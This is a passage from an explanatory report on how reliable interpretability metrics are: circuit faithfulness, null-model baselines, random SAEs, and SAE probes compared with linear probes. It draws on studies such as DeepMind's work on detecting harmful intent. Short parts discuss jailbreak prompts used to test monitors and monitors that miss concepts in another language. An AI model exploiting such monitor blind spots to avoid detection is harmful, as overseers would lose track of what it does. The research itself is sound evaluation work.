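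To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared for all five sets and added edges that appeared for only one. If the added edges were specialised for rarer words, they should have helped mainly with those words. But they helped the other sets between 81% and 97% as much as their own, depending on the model. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

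Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the tests detected differences in both structure and function.

The circuits also passed basic quality checks. Each of the 75 circuits outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of edges. Removing the circuit cut accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to no more than 0.44% in the others. Beating random edges is a fairly weak test, because the random sets did not have to form connected paths through the model, but it does show that the circuits' performance did not come from their size alone.

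This evidence weakens the inference that circuits with different edges implement different mechanisms. It is not a direct test of the circuits Chen and colleagues found, which overlapped far less and came from a search designed to separate them. Makou and colleagues agree that one discovered circuit does not identify a unique mechanism.

The results from Makou and colleagues are another reason to ask which prompts a developer used. In the largest model, circuits found on less common words had an accuracy of 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words had an accuracy of 71.7% on less common ones. They attribute this difference to the smaller size of the common-word circuits. A developer that used only common words to find and test a circuit would miss its lower accuracy on less common ones.

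### When the higher score belongs to the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* also casts doubt on whether the score can identify a good circuit, which may be enough for a regulator even if other circuits are possible. Besides comparing circuits from automated searches, the researchers made their own by swapping some components of known circuits for others while keeping the size fixed. This ruled out the search method as a cause of bad rankings.

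In one task, a model must complete a span of years with an end year later than the start. Under resample ablation, the worse of two altered circuits got the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs. Under zero ablation, this happened in 53.4% of pairs, and the higher-scoring circuit performed an average of 25.5 percentage points worse on new prompts.

These figures depend on the definition of "worse". The researchers always measured performance on new prompts under resample ablation, even when they had used a different ablation to compute faithfulness. The large errors under zero ablation therefore partly reflect differences between the two ablations, neither of which measures the model's mechanism directly.

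The resampling results are a fairer test because both measurements use the same kind of ablation. Among circuits that automated methods found in pretrained language models, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. A small difference in faithfulness is therefore a poor reason to choose one circuit over another, although the average loss in performance from a wrong choice was only about one to two percentage points.

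Using several scores did not solve the problem. The researchers compared a score based on the whole output distribution with scores based on differences in logits and probabilities. The worse circuit scored better on all three measures in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or about 8%, among the circuits discovered in pretrained models.

The researchers suspected that ablation disturbs the components inside the circuit as well as those outside it. A retained attention head still receives signals from ablated components, so its inputs differ from those it normally receives. The circuit that performs best on those altered inputs may not be the one that best reproduces the model.

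To test this, the researchers selected 100 pairs that faithfulness ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts. They restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits and scored the pairs again. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases. In 60 of those cases, restoring about 5% of the restorable groups of connections was enough. The researchers allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the experiment shows that these disturbances can cause wrong rankings but does not give developers a simple way to know which signals to restore.

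### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

An explanation of a model's behaviour should also cover its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a circuit did this by separating the prompts the model answered correctly from those it got wrong, then measuring how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model in each group.

Wang's IOI circuit, which has a faithfulness of 0.956 under mean ablation, matched GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The test had only two possible answers, so the circuit chose the correct name on the rest of the model's errors. Random guessing would have reproduced about half of the errors. Circuits from three automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of them.

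An overall average would hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors, because those errors are rare. In a later test set, GPT-2 small got 225 of 26,000 prompts wrong. A circuit that matched every correct answer and none of the errors would still agree with the model on more than 99% of prompts.

Under resample ablation, Wang's circuit reproduced more of the model's errors (40.6%), even though its faithfulness fell to 0.644. But it also matched fewer of the correct answers (91.2%), and a circuit that makes more mistakes will reproduce some of the model's mistakes by accident. The higher error match therefore doesn't necessarily make the circuit a better explanation in that setting.

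The errors could also be answers the model chose by such a narrow margin that any small disturbance would reverse them. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers chosen by similar margins. The gap shrank in several tests on multiple-choice science questions but remained for all the IOI circuits.

Adding 63 attention-head outputs to Wang's circuit, each at a particular kind of token position, raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points, and random additions of matched size did less well. So the original circuit had omitted components that helped cause the model's mistakes.

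Putting more weight on errors during the search was less successful. In a test with ACDC, it raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Some circuits reproduced errors about as well as correct answers. On a Python documentation completion task, one automated circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers under mean ablation. Its faithfulness was only 0.651, so a developer choosing circuits by that score might have rejected it.

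Regulators reading a safety filing often want to know why a model fails, and a high average faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit explains the failures. Suppose the developer's circuit explains how the model refuses harmful requests. If the model sometimes complies and the circuit refuses in those cases, the circuit cannot explain the dangerous behaviour, even if its average faithfulness is 0.90.

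### A fuller version of the 0.90

The developer could replace its single figure with a short table. The additional values here are also invented.

| Measurement | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, logit difference | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Everything ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit only | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Everything except the circuit | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Same answer when the model is right | 99% | 92% |
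| Same answer when the model is wrong | 15% | 40% |

Below the table, a paper reporting a faithfulness score should give the number of edges in the circuit and in the model, and say whether the scores come from testing exactly those circuit edges. It should describe the prompts, the dataset used for averaging and the token positions ablated. It should also report how much the scores vary between prompts, including the worst cases. All of these measurements should come from prompts that weren't used to search for the circuit.

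A regulator should ask how the developer chose this circuit. If the developer ran the search several times, it can report how many circuits it found, how well each performed and which edges recurred. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the edges that appear in most runs as a practical way to find stable structure. The developer can then test the circuit on other kinds of prompt, such as those with rarer words or a different word order. It is easy to compare the circuit with the same number of random edges, but a comparison with an untrained network is a stricter test, since some methods find plausible circuits there too.

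For an important safety claim, the developer should also use the circuit to predict the effects of changing individual components. It could choose components inside and outside the circuit, write down the predicted effect of changing each one, and then make those changes in the full model. If changing a component outside the circuit alters the behaviour, the circuit is missing something. If the behaviour doesn't change, there may still be a redundant pathway, because the effect of some pathways shows up only when several components are changed together, as with the three core IOI edges in GPT-2.

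## Comparing the score with a system that has nothing to find

A developer can test any of its three figures by applying the same procedure to a null model, a system that has learned nothing. If an SAE for an untrained network also gets an auto-interpretability score of 0.84, the developer's 0.84 is no evidence that its model has learned anything. The result depends on which null model the developer chooses, because almost any score looks good compared with a weak one.

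### From a null model to a p-value

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis then found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper proposes a similar exercise for neural networks, which has four steps:

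1. Choose a null model that lacks what the score is supposed to show but otherwise resembles the real system.
2. Run the identical pipeline on it, with the same text, settings and number of attempts.
3. Repeat this with new random draws until there are B null scores.
4. Report the difference between the real score and the average null score, together with a p-value.

If k of the null scores are at least as high as the real one, then

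p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

Suppose the developer compares its circuit, which has a faithfulness of 0.90, with 100 random circuits that have the same number of edges. The random circuits average 0.06 and the best scores 0.31. None reaches 0.90, so k is 0 and p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If the developer's circuit were just another random draw, it would have a 1 in 101 chance of scoring highest. If three random circuits had scored 0.90 or more, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04.

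The test is valid for any number of null models, but using fewer raises the smallest p-value it can produce. With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The developer should also report the difference in scores, here 0.84, because a p-value does not measure the size of the advantage. If the best random circuit had scored 0.89, p would still be 1/101. The developer should also count how many circuits it tested. If it tested 20 and reported the best one, it could use a threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which would require at least 399 random circuits to reach.

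The developer in this example also didn't follow the second step, because it searched for its own circuit but generated the random ones without a search. The result therefore shows only that its circuit's edges matter more than arbitrary edges. All 75 circuits that Makou and colleagues found passed this kind of test. The developer would need to run the search on networks with random weights to learn whether the search would find an equally good circuit where no mechanism exists.

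This comparison requires a different score. An untrained model has no preference for the right name, so ablation barely changes its behaviour and the faithfulness formula divides by almost zero. The developer could instead measure how closely each circuit reproduces its own network's outputs, whatever those outputs are.

### What each null model rules out

Each null model removes something different, so a score that is high compared with one may be ordinary compared with another. Several of those below concern the model's embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before its first layer runs.

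| Null model | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Random circuits of equal size | Any set of this many edges would score as well |
| Model with fresh random weights | The text and the architecture produce the score without training |
| Random weights matched in scale to the trained ones | The size of the trained weights produces the score, not their arrangement |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | The embeddings already contain the information |
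| Shuffled labels or descriptions | The classifier or judge would do as well with the wrong answers |
| Partly trained or partly frozen SAE | The SAE's own training adds little |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much the choice of comparison matters for simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. In one experiment, the classifiers used activations from BERT, an older Google language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the researchers repeated the experiment on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the trained model's results were not significantly better than the copies' at any layer.

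In a second experiment, the classifiers identified parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain grammatical information. Even a random network passes on a trace of each word, and a classifier can learn from that trace alone that "the" is an article. Because a classifier can get much of the answer from the words themselves, beating guesswork is too weak a test of what the model computes.

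In the third experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from Pythia-160M's activations. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. For the null model, the researchers kept these embeddings and randomised the layers above them, and the last layer accounted for about 38%. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations of the null scores higher, although the improvement in variation explained was modest. If the researchers had also randomised the embeddings, they could have credited the later layers with information the embeddings already contained.

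### Interpretable latents in untrained language models

The most direct test of auto-interpretability scores comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using the same settings for five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
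- the model as it stood before any training;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, drawn so that each weight matrix kept the mean and variance of its trained counterpart;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- a noise control, which kept all the trained weights but replaced the embedding of every token with fresh random numbers each time the token appeared.

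In the control, the word "Paris" starts from a different random vector every time it occurs, so the activations contain no consistent trace of the text. Heap and colleagues expected the control's latents to score no better than chance.

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and judged them, mainly by fuzzing. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one (0.5 for random guessing).

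On the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. On the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The reconstruction scores of the trained and randomised models were much closer to each other than to the control's.

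Auto-interpretability scores were high for the randomised models, which had the text without the trained weights, but not for the control, which had the trained weights but no text. If the high fuzzing scores had come merely from counting the marks in each passage, the control should probably have scored well too.

Models with weights matched in scale to the trained model's resembled it more closely than the untrained originals did, especially in the total size of the latents' values. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights considerably. A developer that compared its model only with an untrained original might therefore report a difference that comes from the scale of the weights.

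Loss recovered has no clear meaning for a model with random weights, because such a model predicts text so badly that replacing its activations hardly changes the loss. To test its 97% score, the developer has to keep the trained model and randomise the SAE instead.

### The measure that did separate them

Heap and colleagues expected the randomised models to have simpler latents, and their examples suggest they were right. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one latent responded to the word "trainers" whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical training equipment or running shoes. In a model with randomised weights, another responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. A latent that tracks one word is easy to describe correctly, even if the model doesn't understand the word.

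To measure this, they took the passages that activated a latent most strongly and calculated p_i, the share of the latent's total activation that fell on each distinct token. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

A latent that activates only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent ideas that many different words can express. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower and did not show the same increase. Entropy therefore showed a difference between the trained and randomised models that the average auto-interpretability scores had not shown.

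Entropy would make a poor reporting target, however, because the noise control had consistently high entropy. A latent that responds to unrelated tokens at random gets a high value without representing anything. Plotting entropy against auto-interpretability for each latent was more useful. The randomised models' latents became harder to describe as they responded to more tokens. Only the trained model also had latents that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions well. A developer could report how many such latents the same pipeline found in its model and in a randomised copy.

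### Are the descriptions of an untrained network wrong?

One can read these results as a success for SAEs. A random network does not destroy the structure of its input, so a latent that responds to "trainers" tracks something real in that input, and the description "the word trainers" is correct. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility and illustrate it with a short calculation.

Suppose an embedding x is a sum of a few feature directions plus some noise:

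x = Dz + noise,

where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The new vector is again a sum of a few directions, now the columns of WD, with the same sparse z. An SAE could recover z from either vector. Real networks also apply nonlinear steps. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, the outputs were fairly sparse even when the inputs had no sparse structure. So random networks may create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains the results for language models.

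The objection supports the accuracy of the descriptions but not the usual reason for reporting the score. A regulator who reads "auto-interpretability 0.84" in a safety report wants to know what the model learned, and would find out little about that from many correct descriptions of single words.

Earlier studies did find a gap between trained and random networks. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that auto-interpretability scores distinguished the two well in a one-layer transformer, and a 2024 study of chess found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues consider the one-layer result consistent with the gap in their own smallest models. They suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. In text, a concept often has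 its own rare word, which a random network can pass along intact.

The size of the gap therefore depends on the model and the data, so a developer cannot take it from a paper about another model. Heap and colleagues tested only Pythia models and repeated the measurements with five random seeds only for the smallest. Their results show that a high score can occur without training, but not how much of the developer's 0.84 would remain.

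### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model trained and removed learning from the SAE. They built three baselines on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 latents:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps the random direction it started with, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
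- In the frozen encoder, random numbers determine which inputs each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on reconstruction, auto-interpretability and two further tests. In the probing test, researchers find the single latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, then train a simple classifier on that latent. Guessing scores 0.50. In the editing test, researchers change latents to alter one fact while leaving others alone. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as its language. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

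The paper's headline scores for the baselines are 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for trained SAEs. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The results for one design, BatchTopK, with an L0 of 160 were as follows.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
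| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, which covered three layers of two language models, two SAE designs and five versions of the baselines. They were significantly better at probing in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20. So Korznikov and colleagues' word "match" is too strong for the results as a whole. But a regulator shown only a probing score of 0.69 could not tell that the latents' directions were random.

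Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing results to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track a concept by chance, and the test selects the one that tracks it best. The same selection effect raises a developer's score when they choose the best of several runs, but here the selection happens within the test.

The soft-frozen decoder's directions can still move partway toward real features. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to about 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so most of the performance did not depend on the extra freedom to move. However, the encoder could still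 learn in both cases, and none of the three baselines freezes both the encoder and the decoder of the SAE.

The editing scores are harder to interpret in other parts of the models. An edit that did nothing would never change the target fact and would always preserve the others, so it should score about 0.50. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The scores were similar there because the trained SAEs were barely editing anything.

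A null model can also score poorly for reasons unrelated to what the comparison is meant to test. In one comparison on Llama-3-8B, a frozen decoder with directions drawn uniformly at random scored 0.69 on probing. Another version, with directions drawn to resemble the model's activations, explained none of the variance and scored 0.50. The trained SAE scored 0.80, an advantage of 0.11 over the first version and 0.30 over the second. Korznikov and colleagues recommend the second version's initialisation for frozen decoders because it had worked better on Gemma-2-2B. A developer should therefore report every null model it tried and compare its own score with the highest null score.

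Auto-interpretability scores are lower for some badly trained SAEs. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-1B on one million tokens, compared with 100 million in their main experiments. The scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in later ones. But SAEs with very small dictionaries and only four active latents per token had similar scores to the full-sized ones, even though they reconstructed the activations much worse.

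Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with completely random ones on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, by looking at the images that activated rare latents. Some trained latents in two of the four layers corresponded to clearer concepts. Many trained latents in the other two layers were ambiguous, and the difference from the random SAEs was not always sharp.

### An algorithm that the network does not run

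Interpretability researchers sometimes go beyond circuits and claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They test these claims with interchange interventions. For example, an algorithm for the IOI task might have one internal variable, which records whether the person acting in the second half of the sentence is the first or second person named.

In "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the actor is the first person named, so the algorithm outputs the second name, "Mary". In "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", the actor is the second person named. If a researcher copies the variable's value from the second prompt into the first, the algorithm should output "John". The researcher then makes the corresponding swap inside the network and checks whether it also outputs "John". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after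 which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

It is difficult to find the part of the activation that corresponds to the variable, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation as a new list of numbers of the same length. They assign some of those numbers to the variable, swap the assigned numbers between prompts, and reverse the map to get an activation that the network can use. Training adjusts the map so that the swaps produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible.

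*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, such a test can succeed for any algorithm and any network that satisfy a few conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations, that at each layer every possible answer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network solves the task. The network also needs enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

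A map can then work like a very large lookup table. Since each prompt has its own activation, the map can encode which prompts are involved in a swap and what the algorithm would answer, then return an activation that the rest of the network turns into that answer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only needs to have distinct activations and a way to produce each answer.

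The proof assumes that the network gives the right answers, though it may reach them by a different method. Sutter and colleagues dropped that assumption in their experiments, which used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and maps built from small reversible networks. With a complex enough map, untrained models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the IOI algorithm, although they could not do the task. The two smallest models never learned it, and after full training they scored lower than their untrained versions. A developer that published only the trained model's score would hide the fact that the untrained version had scored higher.

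Simpler maps gave more informative results. When the map could only rotate or reflect the activations, its accuracy on the largest model roughly followed the model's progress during training and came close to 100% only at the end. Most researchers use linear maps like these, which assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, but some evidence suggests that models store certain concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map should be.

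The choice of map can also change a conclusion about where a computation happens. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps suggested that two intermediate results became hard to locate by the third layer, but more complex maps found them almost perfectly in every layer.

Another check is to test the map on new data. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on prompts with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on prompts with different names. The map had apparently learned the training names rather than a general mechanism. A developer that reports interchange intervention accuracy should therefore describe the map, test it on new names, and give the score of the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the model.

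### Beating the null model

The invented developer could extend its auto-interpretability figure like this:

> Auto-interpretability 0.84. Same pipeline on 20 copies of the model with random weights matched in scale: average 0.79, highest 0.82, p = 1/21.

These null scores are invented too. They would show that training probably contributed something, but that most of the 0.84 was available without it. The test takes substantial compute because the SAE must be retrained for each copy. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE on a small model, so 20 of them would take ten days. Tests with shuffled descriptions or random circuits require no retraining and take much less compute.

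*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of test a low bar. In the example of two components that both copy the input, a circuit with only one of them easily beats an empty circuit but is still incomplete. Comparing it with more null models would not reveal the missing component, because several explanations fit the same evidence.

A significant difference from the baseline does not show that an explanation is useful. Trained SAEs explained more variance than every frozen baseline, but at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B they were no better at editing facts than SAEs with soft-frozen decoders. An SAE that only matches its baseline may still edit facts well enough for some purposes. The developer can find out only by trying it on the task and comparing it with other methods.

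## Comparing the score with performance on real tasks

Suppose the invented developer wants to use its SAE to flag harmful requests. It can check whether SAEs with higher auto-interpretability scores flag those requests more accurately, and whether any SAE outperforms a simple classifier trained on the same activations. If higher-scoring SAEs are no more accurate, the score is a poor guide to choosing one for this task. If the simple classifier outperforms them all, the developer has no reason to use an SAE here, even one that scores 0.84.

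In tests on several tasks, higher scores only weakly predicted better performance, and simple methods usually beat sparse autoencoders. But some of the tasks also turned out to be unreliable measures.

### When better reconstruction does not carry over

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test SAEs on more than reconstruction and sparsity. Its eight metrics fall into four families:

- Reconstruction contains only loss recovered.
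- Interpretability contains only the auto-interpretability score.
- Concept detection contains sparse probing, which classifies text using one or a few latents, and a measure of feature absorption.
- Feature disentanglement contains four tests of whether someone can change or remove one concept without disturbing others.

There are four disentanglement tests. RAVEL is the fact-editing test that moves Paris to Japan. In the unlearning test, researchers suppress latents that are active on hazardous biology text, then check whether the model gets worse at hazardous biology questions but not at others. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measure how ablating a few latents affects simple classifiers.

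Of the SAE families, Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries to learn broad and narrow features at the same time, showed the clearest mismatch between reconstruction and performance on other metrics. Among SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs of equal sparsity. But at typical values of L0 they had the best results on five of the eight metrics (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP), so a researcher who chose a design by reconstruction alone would have rejected them.

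Similarly, larger dictionaries generally raise loss recovered and auto-interpretability. But when Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR fell for most designs. SCR ablates a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but SCR still fell when the researchers varied that number.

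These results show that the metrics disagree. They are weaker evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better, because their advantage on SCR did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M, and a later audit found both SCR and TPP unreliable.

### Interpretability and steering

A more direct test asks whether SAEs with higher auto-interpretability scores are better at steering, which means changing what a model writes by adding a latent's direction to its activations:

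x_steered = x + αmv,

where v is the latent's direction, m is a typical large value of its activation, and α sets the strength. Adding the capital-cities latent should make the model write more about capital cities.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE they steered with 100 latents while the model followed ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and reading fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

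3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

A response with marks of 1, 2 and 2 gets a score of 1.5, but if any of the three marks is zero, the score is zero. Steering too weakly leaves out the concept, and steering too strongly ruins the answer.

Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between auto-interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This means that in about 65% of all possible pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better at steering, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and indistinguishable from zero among those with an L0 of 160 or more.

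To find latents that steer well, Wang and colleagues then ranked them by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. They tried groups of high-ranking latents and kept the best group for each SAE. The average steering score on Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.133 to 0.328, though part of the gain probably comes from keeping only the best group.

The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from this selection was −0.069, close to zero. The paper presents this as evidence that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears, but percentage gain is a poor measure of usefulness. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, and one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100%, yet the second still steers better. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether more interpretable SAEs steer better with well-chosen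 latents.

### Detecting a concept with a simple classifier

SAEs have done worse in comparisons with simple alternatives. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task they trained probes, small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. Ordinary probes used the activations directly, with logistic regression and four other standard methods. SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average values differed most between the yes and no examples.

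The researchers wanted to avoid picking the best SAE after seeing the test data, so they simulated someone choosing from a set of tools, which they call a quiver of arrows. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on separate validation data and measured only that probe on the test data. They did this once with SAE probes in the set and once without. If SAEs are useful, adding them should improve the average result.

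With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes made average performance slightly worse. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a few meaningful latents might keep a probe from learning chance patterns in the training data. They tried as few as two training examples, and they tried data in which one answer was as rare as 5%. Neither condition produced a meaningful average gain. SAE probes also failed to beat logistic regression when up to half the training labels were wrong. The researchers compared the two methods directly in that condition because wrong labels also corrupt the validation data.

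The researchers also tested probes on data that differed from the training data. In one task, the probe had to recognise sentences containing "living room". A latent labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms did this almost perfectly in English, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase. The label was accurate for English text, but a monitor that relied on it would miss mentions of living rooms in another language.

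The sparsest SAEs also made worse probes than those with a higher L0. Among eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers conclude that reconstruction loss "may not be a great proxy" for the tasks they care about.

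### How a weak baseline makes a method look useful

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest this may be because the result came from one dataset, which may have been among the few where SAE probes do better, and because the comparison was set up in a way that favoured SAE probes.

The Anthropic probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while most of the probes described above used only values from the last token. Taking the maximum makes much more sense for a latent, which is meant to have its own meaning, than for a single entry of an ordinary activation, but the earlier study also took the maximum for its baseline.

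Kantamneni's team repeated the comparison on 60 datasets. SAE probes that used the maximum across tokens outperformed ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of them. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when the researchers added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to and either type of probe could use the last token or the whole text. When both types used only the last token, the rate was 2.2%.

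A developer could therefore more than double its SAE's win rate by leaving out one reasonable baseline, even without knowing that the baseline existed. In the same post, the researchers write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that their own promising results kept disappearing when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

### Steering with a prompt instead

Prompting is the simplest way to make a model write about a concept such as capital cities. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting and other methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts were written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, taken from Neuronpedia. A language model wrote texts that expressed each concept, and the researchers compared these with texts that did not. The detection test included difficult negatives, such as texts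 that used a related word in another sense.

Several rival methods used 144 labelled examples per concept. Difference in means computes a direction by taking the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracting the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains a direction to detect the concept and steer the model at the same time. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights. The averages over the four layers were as follows.

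| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The two SAE rows compare choosing a latent by its auto-interpretability description with choosing one by labelled examples. Each concept was a latent's own description, so that latent should have been good at detecting texts written to match it, but its AUC was only 0.695. When the researchers used the labelled examples to choose a latent, the AUC rose to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a better latent for the concept than the one with that description. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the descriptions,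 which tend to name particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

Choosing a better detector did not improve the steering score, which fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. A latent can reliably indicate that a concept is present without having much influence on what the model writes.

The last row also shows a weakness in the benchmark. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, reached 0.914, almost the same as the better SAE result. A high detection score on these texts is therefore limited evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept.

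### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The study closest to the developer's intended use came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training data. Linear probes did better and needed little compute. According to notes on the work, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, the unfamiliar prompts used new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals), and the linear probes were nearly perfect.

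The DeepMind team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and parallel work. DeepMind had produced Gemma Scope, so it had no obvious reason to favour a negative answer. But the result concerns one kind of detection, so it would not justify dismissing every use of an SAE. If a developer monitors requests with an SAE, a regulator would have good reason to ask how accurate a linear probe is on the same requests.

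### Where SAEs may still help

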